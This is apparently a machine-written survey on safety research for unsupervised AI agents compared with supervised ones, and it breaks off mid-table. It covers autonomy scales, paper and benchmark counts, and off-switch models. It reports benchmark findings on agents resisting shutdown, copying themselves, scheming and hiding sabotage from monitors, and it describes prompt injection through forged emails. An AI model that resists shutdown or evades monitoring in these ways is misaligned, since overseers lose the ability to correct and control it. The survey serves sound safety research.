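# Safety research on fully autonomous AI agents compared with supervised AI systems

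## What does it mean for an AI agent to be fully autonomous?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes actions towards a goal as well as writing text. It can search the web, edit files, run programs, send email or make payments. Some agents ask a person before they do anything consequential, and others work unwatched for hours. A fully autonomous agent plans and acts with no human approving, watching or correcting it while it runs. People still built it, somebody usually gave it its task, and a person or company can be responsible for the outcome. In a supervised system, a human reviews, approves or watches the outputs or actions while the system is in use.

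The distinction matters for safety because a human reader stands between a chatbot's output and its effects. Malicious code written by a chatbot often does harm only once somebody runs it, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), whereas an agent can run the code itself.

Engineers were grading the autonomy of machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history of these scales with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea equipment, and includes the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers now use. The vocabulary for AI agents is less settled. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition even of "agent". OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses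 that the model directs its own process and use of tools.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes early chatbots as answering in a single pass, with no outside loop to correct the answer and no lasting memory. A model needs tools, a loop and some form of memory to become an agent.

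A tool is a function that ordinary software can carry out, such as running a command or reading a file. The developer gives the model a written list of tools, and the model can respond with a request to use one of them, known as a tool call. A surrounding program called the harness, not the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's coding agent, this cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

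Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for software developers, illustrates the loop with a short job in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts.

1. The model requests the command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns three failures.
2. The model requests the contents of the file and of its tests, and the harness supplies both.
3. The model requests an edit to the file and then a second test run. All three tests pass.
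4. The model writes a sentence reporting the fix. Since this message contains no tool call, the loop ends.

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in a run. No step in this trajectory needed a person. The software sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one. In this run, a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. A person takes part only where the developer has arranged it, for instance by having the harness pause before certain tool calls and wait for an answer.

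An agent's memory is mostly the accumulated record of the session, which the harness resends to the model at every step. The record grows with each tool call, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. It has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. As the record approaches this limit, the harness automatically replaces the older part with a summary, a process called context compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive compaction, and advises developers to put standing rules in a separate file that the harness inserts into every request. A user who is following the session can notice that an instruction has vanished and repeat it, but in an unsupervised run nobody is there to do this.

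### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) contains the most widely adopted scale for agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. The paper illustrates the levels with a research request about the economic effects of AI. Paying a supplier's invoice is a shorter example of the same differences.

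| Level | User's role | How the invoice gets paid | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | A clerk checks the invoice against the order and enters the payment. The agent reads off the amount or suggests a budget code when the clerk asks. | Everything; the agent acts only on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the work. The agent matches the invoice to the order while the clerk queries a delivery charge with the supplier. | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's share at any point |
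| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk which budget should bear the cost. | Answer, comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent checks the invoice, prepares the payment and asks for a yes or no before any money leaves. | Approve or refuse, and supply passwords |
| L5 | Observer | The invoice arrives by email and the agent checks and pays it. If the order number is missing, the agent tries other ways of matching it. | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

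The model, tools and computer can be identical in all five rows. L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks the clerk questions at both levels. An L3 agent asks open questions whose answers shape the work, while an L4 agent has already made the choice and needs only a signature, or help with an obstacle it cannot get past. An L5 agent handles even those obstacles itself. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng and colleagues describe an L5 agent as one that keeps trying solutions until it solves a problem, or changes its approach to avoid the problem, while the user can neither give input nor change the course of the work.

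L5 is close to full autonomy in the sense of no human taking part, but an L5 agent can still have a human supervisor of a limited kind, such as someone who reads its log as it runs and can switch it off. Agents at lower levels can also lack a human supervisor. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, and give the example of a chatbot that becomes the user of a specialised medical agent by consulting it. Two agents could therefore collaborate at L2 with no human taking part or watching.

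### Competing definitions of full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. It ranks systems by how much of the program's behaviour the model determines. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then chooses a tool and its inputs, and then, as a "multi-step agent", controls which steps to take and when to finish. At all these levels, people still determine which functions exist. At the highest level, the model creates new functions and runs them.

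The two scales sort the same agents differently. Suppose the L5 invoice agent can only read an invoice, look up an order and send a payment. Nobody oversees it, yet Mitchell and colleagues would class it as a multi-step agent because its developers fixed the list of things it can do. A coding agent that writes new scripts, but runs each one only after a programmer approves it, still matches their description of the top level, "Model creates & executes new code". The words "beyond predefined constraints" may be meant to exclude such a case, but it remains unclear how loose the constraints must be before an agent counts as fully autonomous.

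Mitchell and colleagues' definition takes into account how much developers control the code an agent can use, which the user's role leaves out. They point out that developers with this control can prevent whole classes of harm in advance, for example by blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open security holes that no developer foresaw. Two L5 agents may therefore differ greatly in the damage they could do, even if both are equally unsupervised.

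*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which an agent is autonomous only if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a live authorisation that its holder can revoke. The firm that owns the invoice agent can withdraw the agent's authority at any time, so the agent counts as delegated, however many months it runs alone. Hardly any commercial product would qualify as autonomous under this definition.

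Another scale, from Reuth Mirsky, runs from L0 to L5 and sets requirements for the agent itself. An L3 agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at Mirsky's L2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners, even though they sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own. On Feng and colleagues' scale, L2 means close collaboration with a user. Because the same level number means different things on different scales, L1 to L5 in this report refer to Feng and colleagues' scale unless another is named.

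For safety purposes, full autonomy is best defined as the absence of a human during the run. The power to revoke an agent's authority protects nobody while the person who holds it is asleep. The ability to write code is important, but it also affects how much can go wrong in a supervised run, so it doesn't separate autonomous agents from supervised ones.

### The four jobs of a supervisor

"Supervision" covers setting the task, approving actions, watching the run, and stopping or correcting it, though a single person often does all of these together. Staufer and colleagues documented these controls separately for 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025, and the controls vary independently.

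Setting the task is the last job humans hand over to an agent, though they may set it long before the agent acts. On office automation platforms, a person commonly configures an agent once, and each run then starts when an email arrives or a database changes. Staufer and colleagues found six products that work this way with no human involvement during execution. The person who wrote the instructions may never learn that a particular run took place.

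Agents that ask for human approval do so only for some actions. Three command-line agents in the index ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits, and four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. An approver sees one action at a time and can miss problems from earlier in the run. For example, a payment can look correct on the approval screen even though the agent took the account number from a forged email ten steps earlier.

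Monitoring an agent requires a view of its activity and a person watching it. Ten of the 30 products show detailed traces of the agent's actions and reasoning, and five offer a mode for following critical actions live. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. Reading a log the next morning can help explain what went wrong, but it can't stop a payment the agent has already made.

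Stopping and correcting belong together because both change the course of a run, but a product may allow one without the other. The L5 off-switch, for example, can end a run but not redirect it. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 products, but none for four others that execute tasks autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option is to halt every agent at once. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt agents, describes the problem as hardest where the human is at most an occasional overseer.

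Real products combine these jobs unevenly. Users of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, give it a task and then cannot easily steer it until it finishes. Breeze, HubSpot's agent builder, requires approvals by default but lets customers configure agents that run in the background without them, and it is among the four products with no documented way to stop a run. People also don't always use the controls they have. If a programmer starts an agent at midnight and goes to bed, nobody is approving, watching or correcting its work, so the agent is fully autonomous for those hours even if it has a stop button and a live log.

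### Capability, and checks by software

An AI agent's autonomy depends on what it is allowed to do as well as how capable it is. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil use separate scales for what an agent can do and what the organisation allows it to do. They compare the agent to an employee who could complete a task alone but must still get a signature. On their permission scale, the human's role ranges from "hands on" at the lowest level to "mind off" at the highest, where people write policies beforehand and the agent makes decisions within them.

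An AI agent's autonomy can be changed without changing its abilities. In Anthropic's coding software, for example, a developer can run the same model with the same tools in different permission modes. One mode requires approval for tool calls unless a rule already allows them, another allows file edits without approval, and a third skips nearly all permission requests. Anthropic recommends the third mode only for isolated environments.

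The reverse case, a weak agent running unsupervised, deserves more attention for safety. Zheng and colleagues cap an agent's permission at the level of its capability, which is sensible policy, but nothing technical prevents a firm from leaving a weak agent unattended. A test that Feng and colleagues propose could even hide the problem. The evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help in stages until it reaches a target score, and the amount of help determines the autonomy level. An incompetent agent would need a lot of help and so receive a low level, even if its owner runs it with no supervisor.

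Whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself and not on who authorised it, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains. For example, a bank transfer is no easier to reverse if a clerk approved it.

An agent without a human supervisor can still have its actions checked, which is another distinction people often miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode, which the company began making the default on several of its plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, examines each tool call and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In auto mode, software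 therefore does most of the approving, while the user can watch and stop the run. If the user has gone home, the agent has no human supervisor, but the classifier still checks its actions. The return to manual approval works only if someone is there to answer.

Software can handle other parts of supervision. A guardrail is a rule or filter outside the model that blocks or changes an action. A monitor is a program, often another model, that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and flags problems. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can affect. Some of these checks apply decisions that people made earlier. For example, one Claude Code mode runs only the tools a person approved in advance and blocks the rest without prompting anyone. The person approves those tools without knowing what the agent will encounter during the run.

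## How much safety research is there on unsupervised agents?

No one appears to have counted safety research by whether a human supervises the system, so this section relies on indirect measures: the topics of conference papers, the design of agent benchmarks, the questions examined in validation studies, and the safety documents that developers publish. By each measure, work directly relevant to unsupervised agents is a small share of the total. Most of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

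Studies of unsupervised agents would be hard to count directly, even with the full text of every paper, because researchers seldom say what supervision they have in mind. An automated benchmark usually runs an agent with nobody approving its steps because a person would slow the test down, but the results may be meant for a product whose user approves every payment. Many safety techniques also apply in both settings, since a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, for example, can do so with or without supervision.

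### Papers at the main conferences

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading general machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026. For a 2026 count, a language model read every title and abstract, classified 2,328 of the papers (4.2%) as AI safety, and assigned each of those one topic from a list of 17. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

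Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, made a similar count of papers accepted at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Their main subject is how rarely safety research deals with racism against Black people, which required sorting the whole field by topic. They classed 2,182 of 69,290 papers as safety research, after a second reading that removed papers where safety was only a minor topic.

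The table compares the two counts on the ten topics that matter most here. The percentages are shares of safety papers.

| Topic | What it studies | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model as it computes | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | Training a model to act as its developers and users intend | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
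| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to cause failure | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | Deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | Protections against harmful use | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | How people can supervise work they cannot fully check | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Monitoring | Watching a system for signs of trouble | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
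| Multi-agent safety | Risks that arise when agents interact | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people in pursuit of their own aims | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | Limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its developers | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Monitoring, multi-agent safety and control are the topics closest to the problem of unsupervised agents, because they deal with what a system does while it runs and what could stop it. Together they account for 107 papers in the three-conference count, or 4.6% of safety research. Interpretability and alignment training together account for 1,114, or 48%, about ten times as many. In Silva and Oduro's data, the ratio is about thirty to one.

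These ratios are only suggestive. Each paper gets one main topic, so a study of forged emails that hijack an office agent would probably count as red-teaming or adversarial robustness. Research on some of the larger topics can also apply to unsupervised agents. For example, an interpretability method that detects deceptive reasoning inside a model could trigger an alarm when nobody is watching. Conversely, a paper on monitoring may concern a chatbot, or may assume that someone is available to respond to an alarm.

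Both counts also leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The nine conference papers on control in eight years are therefore a poor estimate of how much control research exists, though they suggest that the subject has barely entered mainstream machine learning.

The two counts are also not independent, since they overlap in venues and years and both used DeepSeek language models to read titles and abstracts. When Silva and Oduro had a Google model re-sort a sample, its broad topic group matched the DeepSeek model's for 85% of the papers compared. The definition of safety makes a larger difference. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified as safety research, only 27% met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. Most of the rest were about general reliability or ordinary machine learning.

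In the ten-conference count, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. This subject is the theoretical study of idealised decision-makers. It covers questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal, and is separate from the testing of language models with tools. Its output did not shrink, with six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Its share fell because the total number of safety papers grew nearly fortyfold, from 34 to 1,282. Silva and Oduro connect the change to the arrival of chat models, which brought a wave of work on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards.

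The data on research methods may matter more for unsupervised agents than the topic counts. About 94% of the 2,182 safety papers rely on automated scores, while 0.8% (fewer than twenty papers) draw on systems in actual use and 0.4% audit one. Evidence from deployment matters because agents there meet situations their developers did not plan for, and the absence of a supervisor has real consequences.

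### Benchmarks for agents

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a fixed method of scoring. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test whether language-model agents behave safely. It sorts them by which of ten kinds of risk they mainly cover, and a few count towards more than one.

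Nine benchmarks concern groups of interacting agents, seven concern attacks on an agent's memory, six concern autonomy and control, and another six concern privacy. Five concern prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in material an agent reads are meant to redirect it, and five concern the misuse of tools. Four concern harmful requests from users, four concern misaligned goals, and three concern physical or environmental harm. No benchmark is mainly about robustness, although seven touch on it.

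The six benchmarks on autonomy and control all date from 2025 or 2026:

- RepliBench has 86 tasks that test whether an agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running there.
- SHADE-Arena gives an agent a harmful task to carry out secretly alongside an ordinary one, and measures both its success and how well a monitor detects it.
- AgentMisalignment has nine evaluations of conduct such as avoiding oversight, resisting shutdown and seeking power.
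- PropensityBench uses 5,874 scenarios to estimate what a model would do with dangerous tools if it had them.
- Scheming Propensity tests whether agents try to preserve themselves or acquire resources. Removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3% in one setting, and increasing oversight sometimes raised it by up to 25%.
- Shutdown Resistance ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to see whether they would interfere with being switched off. Grok 4 did so in 97% of trials.

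These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent would act against the people in charge of it. An agent could pass all six and still pay the wrong supplier because it misread an invoice on its third step and based the next twenty steps on that mistake.

A robustness benchmark would check whether an agent behaves the same way when a request is reworded, whether an early error spreads through a long plan, and whether the agent acts on facts it has made up. Li and colleagues suggest that such inconsistency may be among the most common failures in real use. A person approving each step has a chance to catch the first error, so this gap in testing is more serious for agents that run alone.

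The collection also has no benchmark that tests whether safety instructions survive context compaction, or that systematically measures how safety changes over extended use. An agent that works for days will almost certainly need compaction, though one that works for a few minutes may never need it.

The test settings also limit what the benchmarks can show. Li and colleagues class 34 of the 40 as sandboxed, with either real or imitation tools. Four more run real software inside sealed containers, which are also sandboxes in the broad sense. One uses a language model to simulate the tools, and only one runs agents on live systems. In 26 benchmarks the agent has a fixed and limited set of tools, so a good result may show only that it lacked the means to do damage.

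Isolation is a sensible precaution, and nobody should test a self-copying agent on the open internet, but it is uncertain how well results from isolated tests carry over to real use. OpenAgentSafety, a containerised benchmark, found unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of its safety-sensitive tasks even when the user's request was innocent. ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate the tools, reported failures in 23.9% of cases for the safest agent it tested. Li and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign that less realistic tests make agents look safer. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and scoring, so realism alone may not explain the gap.

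### Do the benchmarks agree with each other?

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order, as they would if they all measured one general quality called safety. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table gives the unsafe scores of four of the models, where higher is worse.

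| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench, but AgentDojo's injected instructions succeeded against it every time.

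To measure the overall agreement, Li and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W. It adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks and asks how widely the totals spread. If all the benchmarks favour the same models, some totals will be very low and others very high. If the rankings conflict, the totals bunch together. For *m* rankings of *n* models the formula, leaving aside tied ranks, is

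W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the totals are all equal. Across the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues obtained a W of 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. Four random rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so the data contain no sign of agreement.

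Part of this disagreement is to be expected, since a model can be good at refusing to help criminals but bad at ignoring a forged email, which takes different skills. InjecAgent also hardly ranked the models, because ten of the twelve scored zero. The result doesn't prove that any of the benchmarks is faulty, but a good score on one is little evidence that an agent is safe in other respects. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended has to consider all of them.

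Twenty-four of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour and don't record whether the agent can still do useful work. An agent that refused every request would score perfectly on many of them. Owners who leave an agent to work alone need it to be competent as well as safe, because nobody will be there to finish a job it refuses.

### Validation over time

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, surveyed the literature on validation, which means showing that a system behaves acceptably in use, whether through benchmarks or other evidence. They searched five databases, screened 4,767 records and a few dozen other candidates, and kept 262 papers from January 2019 to March 2026. They included only papers that dealt with systems that act over several steps, and assigned each paper one main subject.

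| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: how well the system acts on its tasks | 105 | 40.1% |
| Safety: harm, attacks and protection against them | 61 | 23.3% |
| Multi-agent: how several agents act together | 47 | 17.9% |
| Regulation: evidence that a regulator or auditor can check | 35 | 13.4% |
| Time: whether behaviour stays acceptable as conditions change | 14 | 5.3% |

The smallest group of studies, which matters most for long unsupervised runs, covers methods for detecting changes in an agent after deployment or renewing the evidence about its safety. An agent's behaviour can change as its memory fills up, its developer updates the model, or the work around it changes, so a test from before deployment may no longer describe the running agent. A human supervisor might notice the difference, but without one the owner depends on these methods.

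Work on the subject has not kept pace with the rest of the field. Seven of the 53 papers published before 2025 (13.2%) were mainly about time, compared with seven of the 209 published since (3.3%).

Even 14 may overstate the amount of relevant research. Eight of those papers contribute an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. All eight were found only in IEEE Xplore, an engineering database with much work on drones, vehicles and other safety-critical machines. Excluding papers found only there leaves six on validity over time. Mirto and colleagues didn't record which papers involve language models, so the number about AI agents in the present sense is unknown.

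Their figures on methods are just as uneven. Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contribute a benchmark. None of the 105, and none of the 47 multi-agent papers, contributes an assurance case. Researchers are producing many scores but rarely using them to argue that a particular agent is safe enough for a particular job.

The ordering is fairly stable. A second reviewer sorted all 262 papers independently and agreed with the first on 86% of them. The second reviewer classed ten papers, rather than 14, as mainly about time, which still leaves that group the smallest. The selection of papers is less reliable, because a single reviewer did the screening and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected ones. Mirto and colleagues also counted papers without judging their quality, so a subject with 14 excellent papers could be better understood than one with 105 poor ones.

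### What developers disclose

Academic papers leave out much of the testing that companies do on their own products. The 2025 AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues covers some of this testing. It has eight safety fields for each of its 30 products: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmark results, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Of the 240 fields, 135 contain no public information.

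Only four agents have their own system card, a document describing how the developer tested the system and what risks it found. They are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The ChatGPT Agent card covers topics such as attempts to bypass its safety rules, help with weapons, hacking ability and autonomy. Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and there is no information about third-party testing for 23.

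The index also provides the closest thing to a comparison by level of supervision. Public safety information is scarcest for the types of product that most often work alone. The main chat assistants usually wait for the user after each turn, and 44% of the safety fields for chat products are empty. The figure is 60% for browser agents, which mostly work at the two highest autonomy levels, L4 and L5, and 66% for business automation platforms, whose agents often run at L3 to L5 once a customer has set them up.

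The type of company probably explains some of this. Many chat products come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish the most about safety in general. Companies that sell business platforms tend to treat safety as data protection and compliance certificates, and they leave many guardrails to the customer. The pattern therefore doesn't show that developers disclose less because their agents are more autonomous.

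Public disclosures are also an incomplete measure of safety research. Staufer and colleagues used only public information, and some of their own examples show how much this can miss. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection but has not documented any safety evaluation of its Comet browser agent. In both cases, the work is relevant but hard or impossible to connect to the safety of the product.

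The empty fields have other possible explanations. The index covers tests of the agent, not of the underlying model, so a product built on a thoroughly tested model can still have blank entries. An empty entry under known incidents may mean that there were none. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the record, but only four of 30 offered substantive comments. A blank field may therefore mean that a company did no testing, keeps its results secret or didn't reply to the request.

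There are good reasons to test the agent itself, because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, safety depends on planning, tools, memory and policies as well as on the model. Nine of the 30 products have published scores for their ability to do tasks, often without matching information on safety, so a lack of time or skill for testing can't fully explain why safety information is missing. Safety research that a developer keeps to itself is little help to a customer deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight.

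### From learning agents to chatbots and back

Safety researchers were studying autonomous agents long before anyone connected a language model to a payment system. Around 2016, much of the technical work dealt with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A typical example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer. Another was a game-playing program that collects points without playing the game as intended, a problem known as reward hacking. Researchers also asked whether such an agent would learn to resist being switched off. They took for granted that the agents ran unsupervised, with nobody approving each action.

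Chatbots shifted safety research toward harmful text and the tricks users employed to get it, which became urgent problems once millions of people were reading a model's answers. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%, while the share on attacking, defending and restricting them rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages are rough because they are based on only 34 papers.

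Researchers are now turning their attention back to agents. Li and colleagues found two agent-safety benchmarks from 2023 and 40 in total by March 2026. One of the two, MACHIAVELLI, continued the earlier period's interest in agents trained to maximise reward. It placed agents in 134 text-based games and found that those trained this way behaved less ethically. According to Staufer and colleagues, more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Few of those papers are about safety, and research on building agents can easily outgrow research on running them safely without supervision.

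The older research on reinforcement-learning agents applies only partly to language-model agents. A reinforcement-learning agent in a game has a numerical reward and a small set of possible moves, while a language-model agent gets its task in ordinary words, can use general-purpose software, and reads text written by strangers who may want to mislead it. Such text can contain prompt injections, which have no close counterpart in a simple simulated game. Reward hacking and resistance to shutdown are problems for both kinds of agent, and the recent benchmarks on autonomy and control cover them again.

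### What researchers want done next

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a meeting in May 2026. It defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals over several steps "with little to no human oversight". Under the heading of agents in the economy, it names these priorities, without ranking them:

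- designing agents to operate safely and confining them to sandboxes, so that mistakes stay contained
- benchmarks that come closer to measuring how reliable agents are in real use
- defences against prompt injection and the hijacking of agents
- real-time monitoring, with the ability to intervene while an agent is running
- adversarial testing of several agents working together
- ways to identify and authenticate agents, so that people can trace their actions

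Several of these are in areas with little published research. Monitoring and multi-agent safety account for 98 of the 2,328 papers in the three-conference count, and only one of the 40 agent benchmarks uses live systems. By contrast, researchers already study prompt injection heavily but still lack a reliable defence. Multi-agent work can also draw on older reinforcement learning research, which has produced methods for getting agents to cooperate, but nobody has yet adapted these methods to the most capable language-model systems.

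The document presents this agenda as useful to business as well as to safety, because doubts about reliability and security are holding back adoption of agents. A companion report on managing the risks sets out ten principles. Several apply whether or not a person is supervising the agent, such as limiting its access to what it needs, testing it before deployment and keeping records for audit. Two others, interruptibility and human oversight, keep a person able to step in. The report describes practice as uneven, with multi-agent systems and the supply chain of agent components still mostly research topics.

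None of the six priorities covers when human supervision could safely end. The closest topic is in a separate part of the agenda, on loss of control. Developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations, and the human operators may struggle to understand how that oversight works. The Singapore AI Safety Institute therefore calls for methods to verify that these AI supervisors are trustworthy.

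## What does human supervision contribute to safety, and what is lost without it?

A supervisor can stop a mistake before it takes effect, and may know things about the task that the agent does not. Both contributions are large in simple theoretical models, but experiments with real reviewers find smaller gains because people approve most of what agents ask to do and overlook many errors. How much removing the supervisor reduces safety therefore depends on how attentive and well informed that person was.

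### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting each step of a task wrong, independently of the other steps. The chance that it completes 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a reviewer checks every step, catches 90% of the errors and has them fixed, only 0.1% of steps go wrong, and the chance of completing the task without an error rises to about 90%.

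For *n* steps, an error rate *e* and a reviewer who catches a share *c* of the errors, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to an error rate of 1%.

| Reviewer | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Catches 40% of errors | 94% | 55% | 5% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 99% | 90% | 61% |

A reviewer adds little to a ten-step task but can determine whether a long one succeeds. An agent working alone has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error, compared with about 690 steps under the better reviewer. An agent that cut its own error rate to 0.1% would do equally well alone. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly argues that small gains in a model's accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of the tasks it can finish.

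The assumption of independence can fail in either direction. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 1% of runs, gets every step of those runs wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is still 1% per step, yet 99% of its runs are flawless. With no supervisor, a misread run continues to the end. Even a reviewer who notices only 5% of errors would almost certainly notice at least one of the hundred errors in such a run, unless the misunderstanding makes every step look reasonable.

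Errors can also become more frequent as a run goes on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, even though the models had been given the plan and the knowledge they needed. Models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before answering reduced it. A 100-step run would have a 37% chance of containing no errors if the error rate stayed at 1% per step, but only about a 13% chance if the rate rose steadily from 1% to 3%. A reviewer who corrects an early mistake may therefore prevent later ones too.

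Reviewers' lapses also cluster. A reviewer who catches every error in nine runs out of ten and isn't looking during the tenth also catches 90% of errors on average. The chance of a clean run is then 94%, slightly better than with steady attention. But the tenth run is effectively unsupervised, and the owner may not know which run it was.

### The value of a veto

The formula treats all errors alike, though paying a thief does more harm than misnaming a file. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that accounts for this difference, devised to study whether a robot would let people turn it off. The robot aims to benefit a human but is unsure whether a particular action would do so. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

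Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| A well-informed human can veto the action | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| There is no human, and the agent does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| There is no human, but the agent can detect a bad result and undo it at a cost of 1 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) | 5.6 |

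The veto is worth 6 because the human knows which case applies and the agent does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent with this goal never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly. An agent that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the human might refuse a good action. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

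Being able to undo a bad result recovers most of the veto's value, but only if the agent reliably notices the result. If it notices a share *d* of bad results, acting is worth −2 + 7.6d, so it must notice more than about 26% of them for acting to be better than doing nothing. The loss of 1 for a reversed result must also include any harm done before the reversal. If nobody can reverse an action, the agent's best choice without a human is again to do nothing.

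Real supervisors often know less than the agent about what it has done. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where each side has information the other lacks. In its example, an assistant has to delete files from a computer that is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system. Only the human knows which. The assistant's code works on only one of the two systems, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the value of running the code.

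| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
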